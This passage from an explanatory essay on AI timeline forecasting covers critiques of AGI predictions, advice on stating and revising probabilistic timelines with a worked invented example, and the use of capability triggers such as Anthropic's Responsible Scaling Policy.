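On the narrow reading, his forecast was almost exactly right, but he judged it himself, and few people in the audience probably thought he meant only his own staff. The forecast failed on the second reading, which is the ordinary meaning of his words. The third reading goes beyond what he said, but many people heard it anyway, because a programmer who learns that AI will write nearly all code is likely to worry about being out of work. AI writing code is different from AI doing an engineer's job, just as AI reading scans was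 different from AI doing a radiologist's job in Geoffrey Hinton's forecast.

A student who gave up programming in 2025 because of this forecast would have been relying on the third reading. A software company deciding whether to buy AI tools needed only something like the first reading to be true, and Amodei's date would have been fairly useful to it.

### Have the people who warned about AI cried wolf?

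In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI have damaged their own cause. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity, helped convince the American government that it had to control the technology, and distracted from present harms such as cybercrime and misinformation. He also fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He is not against preparing for AGI, and thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to do it.

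People on the other side reply that hardly anyone has published a dated forecast of an AI catastrophe that proved wrong. The 2023 open letter in favor of a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. In the same year Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that doesn't end until 2043. Critics often cite demands for regulation instead, but people can ask for a precaution without predicting the danger, just as a road crew might salt a road when the chance of ice is 25%.

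The reply is correct, but an undated warning cannot be proven wrong, so having no failed forecasts is little evidence of good judgement in people who never gave a date. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore cannot settle the dispute yet, but forecasts of capability can be checked, and the results since 2024 mostly contradict Marcus.

In the summer of 2025 he drafted a list of reasons why AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". He saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists and technologists at anything except menial work such as autocomplete for coding, and he struggled to name any field where language models acted without human intervention. Within about 15 months, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and, according to Redwood Research, could often complete enormous software projects if the results were easy to check. Progress was running at 70–90%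 of the speed forecast in the scenario he would have called hype.

Other items on his list have held up better. He wrote that language models make things up and poorly estimate how likely their own beliefs are to be true. He also wrote that expecting engineers to solve every problem on the list in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so his forecast can't be judged yet, and neither can any of the median forecasts for AGI given above. He is also right that no company has delivered AGI.

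Economic effects have so far been about as small as the sceptics expected. Todd, like most forecasters, did not expect large changes in output or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. Revenue of $100 billion a year is very large for two companies of that age and far above most forecasts, but it equals only about a third of 1% of American GDP. AI has now proved famous theorems, while most offices look the same as before. Anyone who took "AGI is near" as a forecast about next year's job market has reason to feel misled, though few careful forecasters made that prediction.

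It is harder to establish whether the warnings have reduced trust in the people who made them. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, eight months after newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast. The invitation suggests that one well-publicised revision did not end his influence, though it does not show that the senators believed him. This fits the research on false alarms, which found a real but usually modest loss of trust.

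Marcus claims that the warnings sped up AI development, but it is hard to give them much of the credit or blame. Company leaders were making bolder promises to the same investors, and customers were paying for products that worked. The warnings could plausibly have contributed, since a forecast can attract money to the technology it describes.

His charge will soon be easier to judge. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now say a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, whereas their scenario treated 2027 only as the single most probable year. If 2028 begins without one and nobody has seriously slowed the research, critics will be able to cite a forecast that missed its date, which they have mostly lacked until now.

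## How to state, act on and revise an AI timeline

Careful wording can prevent much of the confusion that followed AI 2027, when newspapers compared a most likely year with a later estimate of a different kind. It also helps people plan before anyone knows how the forecast turned out. A carefully worded forecast can still miss its date.

### Define the event

An AI timeline needs to name an event that people who disagree about AI would all recognise when it happened. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise definition of the term and for intermediate predictions that people could check.

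A threshold can be ambiguous even when it is stated in numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a safety threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI improves, or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant the rate of improvement. Researchers could become twice as productive well before AI improved twice as fast, for example if they had too little computing power to test their extra ideas.

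A forecaster should also predict an event separately from its consequences. In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, Rode warns that when people link a climate event to a disaster and the disaster doesn't follow, the public may unfairly doubt the science behind the event. "AGI by 2030" and "mass unemployment by 2030" are likewise separate forecasts, and the second could be wrong even if the first is right.

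The same goes for one AI milestone and the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's findings about Anthropic concern only how fast AI is automating AI research. Many people with late timelines expect this automation, but think that a lack of data from other fields will then hold AI up. Those findings give them no reason to change their minds about that.

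A precise event may turn out to be the wrong one to forecast, as when a computer became chess champion but could do little else. Forecasters can limit this risk by publishing one forecast for a narrow event that is easy to check and another for the broad event people care about.

### Give percentiles and state the assumptions

A forecaster can state a timeline in one sentence by giving the dates by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. These dates show planners how much earlier or later the event might come, which a single year does not. A government guarding against a surprise can plan around the 10% date, while a company deciding how long its old business will last may care more about the 90% date. Shane Legg gave his forecast in this form in 2011, so people can still score it. A single year is easy to remember, though, and journalists may quote only the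 middle date anyway. Exact percentages can also make a guess look like a measurement, so the forecaster should say how much of the forecast rests on judgement.

A forecast should state whether it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project's forecasters realised in August 2026 that they had never settled this. Their notes implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues attached a similar condition to their November forecast.

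It now matters a great deal whether an AI timeline allows for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would pace AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without needing people. A forecast that assumes no slowdown is easier to compare with technical evidence, but a planner also needs one that allows for such laws. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out by then. The forecast for planners is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The forecaster should also say beforehand how long a delay must be to count as a slowdown, or they could later use any delay to excuse a miss.

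Dates in titles cause trouble because many people read only the title. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 to explain its title, but newspapers still got it wrong two months later. A year after adding the note, the team called its new forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although the team gave AGI, by its own strict definition, only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A dated title probably attracts readers, and a forecaster who wants one could put the probability beside the date, as in "An even chance of AGI by 2030".

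### Add forecasts that people can check soon

Rode says that if you want the public to believe big predictions, "you first need to convince them that you can make ...". His co-author Fischbeck wants forecasters to make such predictions regularly and about many different quantities. Lifland and Kokotajlo also used theirs to help revise their timeline. Todd found out that his forecast had been too slow because he had published figures for the end of 2026 in his case for AGI by 2030.

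Easy predictions can make a forecaster's track record look better than it is, and someone who is right about benchmarks can still be wrong about AGI. The most useful short-term predictions are those whose outcomes would change the long-term forecast, and the forecaster can say in advance how large the change would be. For example, a forecaster could write, "If no public model has a time horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2027, I will move my median at least two years later."

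### Revise on a schedule and show the old figures

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The next update came late, in August, because the team was busy with other work. The team rushed out the following update in November in response to METR's findings, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Twelve days later Tadepalli, who had at first endorsed METR's findings, complained that people were "updating too quickly".

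A fixed schedule for revisions makes it harder for forecasters to revise only when the news suits them, and it gives them an occasion to report that nothing has changed. But an official with a decision to make next week should not have to wait three months for an important finding. A reasonable compromise is to keep the schedule but allow extra revisions between scheduled dates, labeled provisional until the next scheduled revision.

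Each revision should put the new figure beside the old one for the same event and percentile. The AI Futures Project has published a list of Kokotajlo's medians going back to 2018 and Lifland's going back to 2021. Forecasters should also write down their reasons at the time. Lifland's median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and he later could not remember exactly why.

It is better to publish every change to a forecast than only the latest figure, even though this invites headlines about forecasters who cannot make up their minds. Readers can then see whether a forecaster's revisions always go the same way. If they do, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. Someone who expects next year to lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030, whatever happens in the meantime, should lower it now.

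### A worked forecast

Suppose a group of forecasters publishes this (invented) statement at the end of 2026:

> We forecast when AI will be able to do every job that people do entirely by computer, at no greater cost. We give this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2045. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. We assume that deliberate delays to AI add up to no more than a year. An outside panel will decide whether the event has happened, and we will review these figures every December.

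If the event has not happened by the end of 2027, the group has to remove the 10% it gave to that year and rescale the rest. Of the remaining 90 points, 40 fall in 2028–2030, so the chance by 2030 is 40 ÷ 90, or 44%. If the event has not happened by the end of 2030, 50 points are left, and 40 of them fall in 2031–2045, so the chance by 2045 is 80%.

| What has happened | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2045 |
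|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, end of 2026 | 50% | 90% |
| No arrival by end of 2027 | 44% | 89% |
| No arrival by end of 2030 | – | 80% |

The fall from 50% to 44% reflects 2027 passing without the event, and does not mean that the group has become more sceptical. The group had already allowed for a 10% chance that the event would happen that year, which would raise the figure to 100%, and a 90% chance that it would not, which would lower it to 44%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 50%.

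The median also moves later, from the end of 2030 to some time between mid-2031 and late 2032, depending on how the group spreads its probability after 2030. A newspaper could report this as a delay of a year or two, although nobody in the group has changed their mind. The risk in any one year has gone up, so a quiet 2027 would be a poor reason to relax. The group gave 2027 a 10% chance, but its figures imply about 18% for each of the next three years if the event has not happened by the start of that year.

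At the end of 2027 the group could write:

> We thought the event probably would not happen this year, and it did not. We now give it a 44% chance by the end of 2030 (down from 50% last year) and 89% by the end of 2045 (down from 90%). The year passing without the event is the only evidence we have seen that changes our forecast.

The last two sentences have to be true. If progress had also been slower than expected, the group should lower the figures further and report that part of the change separately.

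If 2030 ends without the event:

> Our median date has passed without the event. We had given it an even chance of happening by now, so this is only weak evidence that our timing was poor. We now give it an 80% chance by the end of 2045, down from the 90% we gave in 2026. Our short-term forecasts, listed below with their results, are a better guide to where we went wrong.

And if the event happens in September 2027:

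> The event has happened. We gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of this year, and our median date was more than three years later. Anyone who planned around that median had far less time than we led them to expect.

A forecaster who gave 10% said that the event probably would not happen, so the group should not add "we warned that this could happen". A fair reader can compare the group with a rival who gave 40%. If the event happens in 2027, the result favours the rival by four to one, but if it does not, the result favours the group by only one and a half to one (90 to 60).

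### One forecast and a record of many

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One AI timeline is not enough to test this, because an event given a 10% chance will sometimes happen even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and usually won't happen even if the forecaster is overconfident.

Twenty separate forecasts are much better evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than one. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events. If 10% is right, there is only about a 4% chance that five or more will happen. If such events happen 30% of the time, the chance is about 76%. Five of the twenty happening would therefore be strong evidence against the forecaster, but if there had been only one forecast and the event happened, the evidence would be weak.

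The twenty events have to be independent. The three percentiles in the worked forecast do not count as three tests, because arrival in 2027 would settle all of them. Scores on several programming benchmarks are not separate tests either, because they tend to rise together. Good calibration over six months does not guarantee good calibration over twenty years, where the studies of long-range forecasts found little skill. But it does give people some reason to trust a forecaster before the long-range date arrives.

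### When to start preparing

People often treat the median date as the time to act, which is far too late for anything that takes years to prepare. If three years of preparation begin three years before the median date, there is still a 50% chance that the event will come before the preparation is finished.

Suppose the preparation costs 5 and averts a loss of 100, in any units. A government that starts at the end of 2026 will be ready at the end of 2029, and one that waits three years will be ready at the end of 2032. Starting early makes a difference only if the loss would fall in the three years between those dates. If the chance of that is 10%, then

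expected saving = 10% × 100 = 10

which is twice the cost. Acting now is worth it whenever the chance is above 5 ÷ 100, or 5%.

A person can be quite sceptical about AI and still pass that test. Someone who gives the event a 3.4% chance in every year, and so has a median date of 2046, still gives about a 9% chance to the years 2030–2032, so the expected saving is 9. Medians of 2030 and 2046 are very different forecasts, but they lead to the same decision here. The calculation also slightly understates the case for acting early, because it counts the whole cost of 5, although a government that waits will probably have to pay that later.

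Several things that the sum leaves out could reverse the answer:

- **The preparation may not work.** If it has less than a 50% chance of averting the loss, the expected saving falls below 5.
- **Acting too early has costs of its own.** Safeguards may be obsolete by the time they are needed, and officials may refuse to pay twice. In the example, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens in the three years that matter. If an early start then costs another 5.6 or more in wasted work and lost support, it no longer pays.
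- **Waiting can bring better information.** This helps only if the information could change the decision and will arrive before it is too late to prepare.
- **Preparation can change the date or the danger.** A government that builds its own AI to be ready for a rival's may make both arrive sooner.
- **The money has other uses.** Another project might save 20 for the same 5.

A loss such as human extinction does not fit the calculation well either, because nobody can recover from it and try again. This permanence makes early action more attractive, but it also lets a tiny probability justify almost any expense. The planner therefore still needs some evidence that the danger is real and that preparation would reduce it.

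Acting too early does the least harm when the steps are inexpensive and can be undone. Szilard's early efforts to control nuclear energy, for example, put little burden on anyone but himself. A government unsure about AI could train specialists and draft emergency powers now, and postpone expensive measures until it has more evidence.

### Triggers instead of dates

A trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that starts an action whenever it happens. With a trigger, a wrong forecast date does no harm. If AI becomes dangerous five years later than expected, the safeguards and their costs come five years later too.

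AI companies already work this way. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give serious help to someone making biological weapons, Anthropic must protect it better against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Version 3.0 of the policy includes a table that matches capability thresholds to the safeguards the whole industry would need.

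Triggers led Anthropic to switch on its stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and nobody had to forecast that month in 2023. But after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) admitted that capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

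The threshold for AI research caused an even longer argument. Anthropic crosses it if AI plays a substantial part in doubling the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the company reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

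On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. If METR's July date is right, the announcement came almost four months late. In that time, AI would have made as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight months. Delays like this are hard to avoid, because a new model's test results can show faster progress only after the research behind the model is finished.

Anthropic's rule deals with the delay by letting the company act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. In November the company relied on what it expected from future models. That is sensible, but the trigger now depends on a forecast. Zinner points out that outsiders cannot check this forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when.

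A company can also rewrite a trigger that has become inconvenient. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious risk even if no model has crossed the threshold, which would make the company's judgement the real trigger. Anthropic does record every change, and some changes clarified wording that readers had found unclear. Requiring an outside body to approve changes to a threshold would be a stronger protection.

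Calendar dates avoid this argument, since nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived. They work best for tasks that the planner controls. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It reported finishing on 6 October 2026, a timing ratio of 0.7. Anthropic judged its own success, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals the company has finished or changed, so anyone can see what it promised and when.

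Whether to use a date or a trigger depends mostly on how long the action takes. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and the danger grows with a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, like METR's latest time horizons. Three years is ten doublings, so the trigger would have to go off when the quantity was only about a thousandth of the dangerous level. Few people would agree that AI at that level required action. Slow preparations therefore have to start based on the probability that the danger will arrive by a given date. Triggers suit measures that take days or months, such as withholding a model from release.

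Even quick measures need a plan. The United States had none when it detected the Soviet bomb in 1949. Anthropic's policy lists actions for its AI research threshold, including keeping central records of all critical development work and systematically testing whether its models behave as intended. But when the company announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". It has also said it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other companies do not.

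A policy can combine a trigger with a date, such as "Begin when a model passes this test, or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first." The policy then takes effect even if nobody can agree on the trigger, and it starts earlier if a model passes the test before 2029.

### Should forecasters give dates at all?

The best argument for publishing dates is that planners have to assume them anyway. A minister who approves a five-year training programme is assuming that the jobs will exist in five years, even if nobody says so. Publishing probabilities makes that assumption explicit, so people can dispute it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors defended their scenario by arguing that when some people make concrete predictions and others publicly disagree, it is possible to judge years later who was right.

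Against this, Rode argues that "[t]ruly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure", since nobody would be left to give the forecaster credit. Forecasters lose some trust each time a predicted date passes without the event, and the experiment on job losses found no gain in support from naming a near date. The argument is strong against dated forecasts of the end of the world but much weaker against forecasts of AI capabilities, because people can see those come true, as several have since 2024.

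Other forecasters prefer to give only a range or a list of triggers. A range discourages false precision, and a trigger directs attention to what people can observe. This is the best policy for someone who knows which problems remain but has little idea how fast others will solve them. But a range can be too wide to be proved wrong, like Licklider's "10 or 500" years. Attaching a probability fixes that, because people can score "an 80% chance between 2028 and 2045", unlike "some time in the next few decades". Planners can use a list of triggers to decide what to watch for, but not to judge whether they have time to finish a three-year project.

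Declining to forecast is the honest choice for people who know no more than their audience. With a base rate of about one in four, many published dates will be badly wrong, and an expert's name can give a guess more influence than it deserves. Declining also keeps attention on preparations that make sense under almost any timeline. But it's a poor choice for people with unusual knowledge, such as researchers at AI companies, who see new models and internal measurements months before the public. If they stay silent, as Wilbur Wright did, planners have to rely on people who know less.
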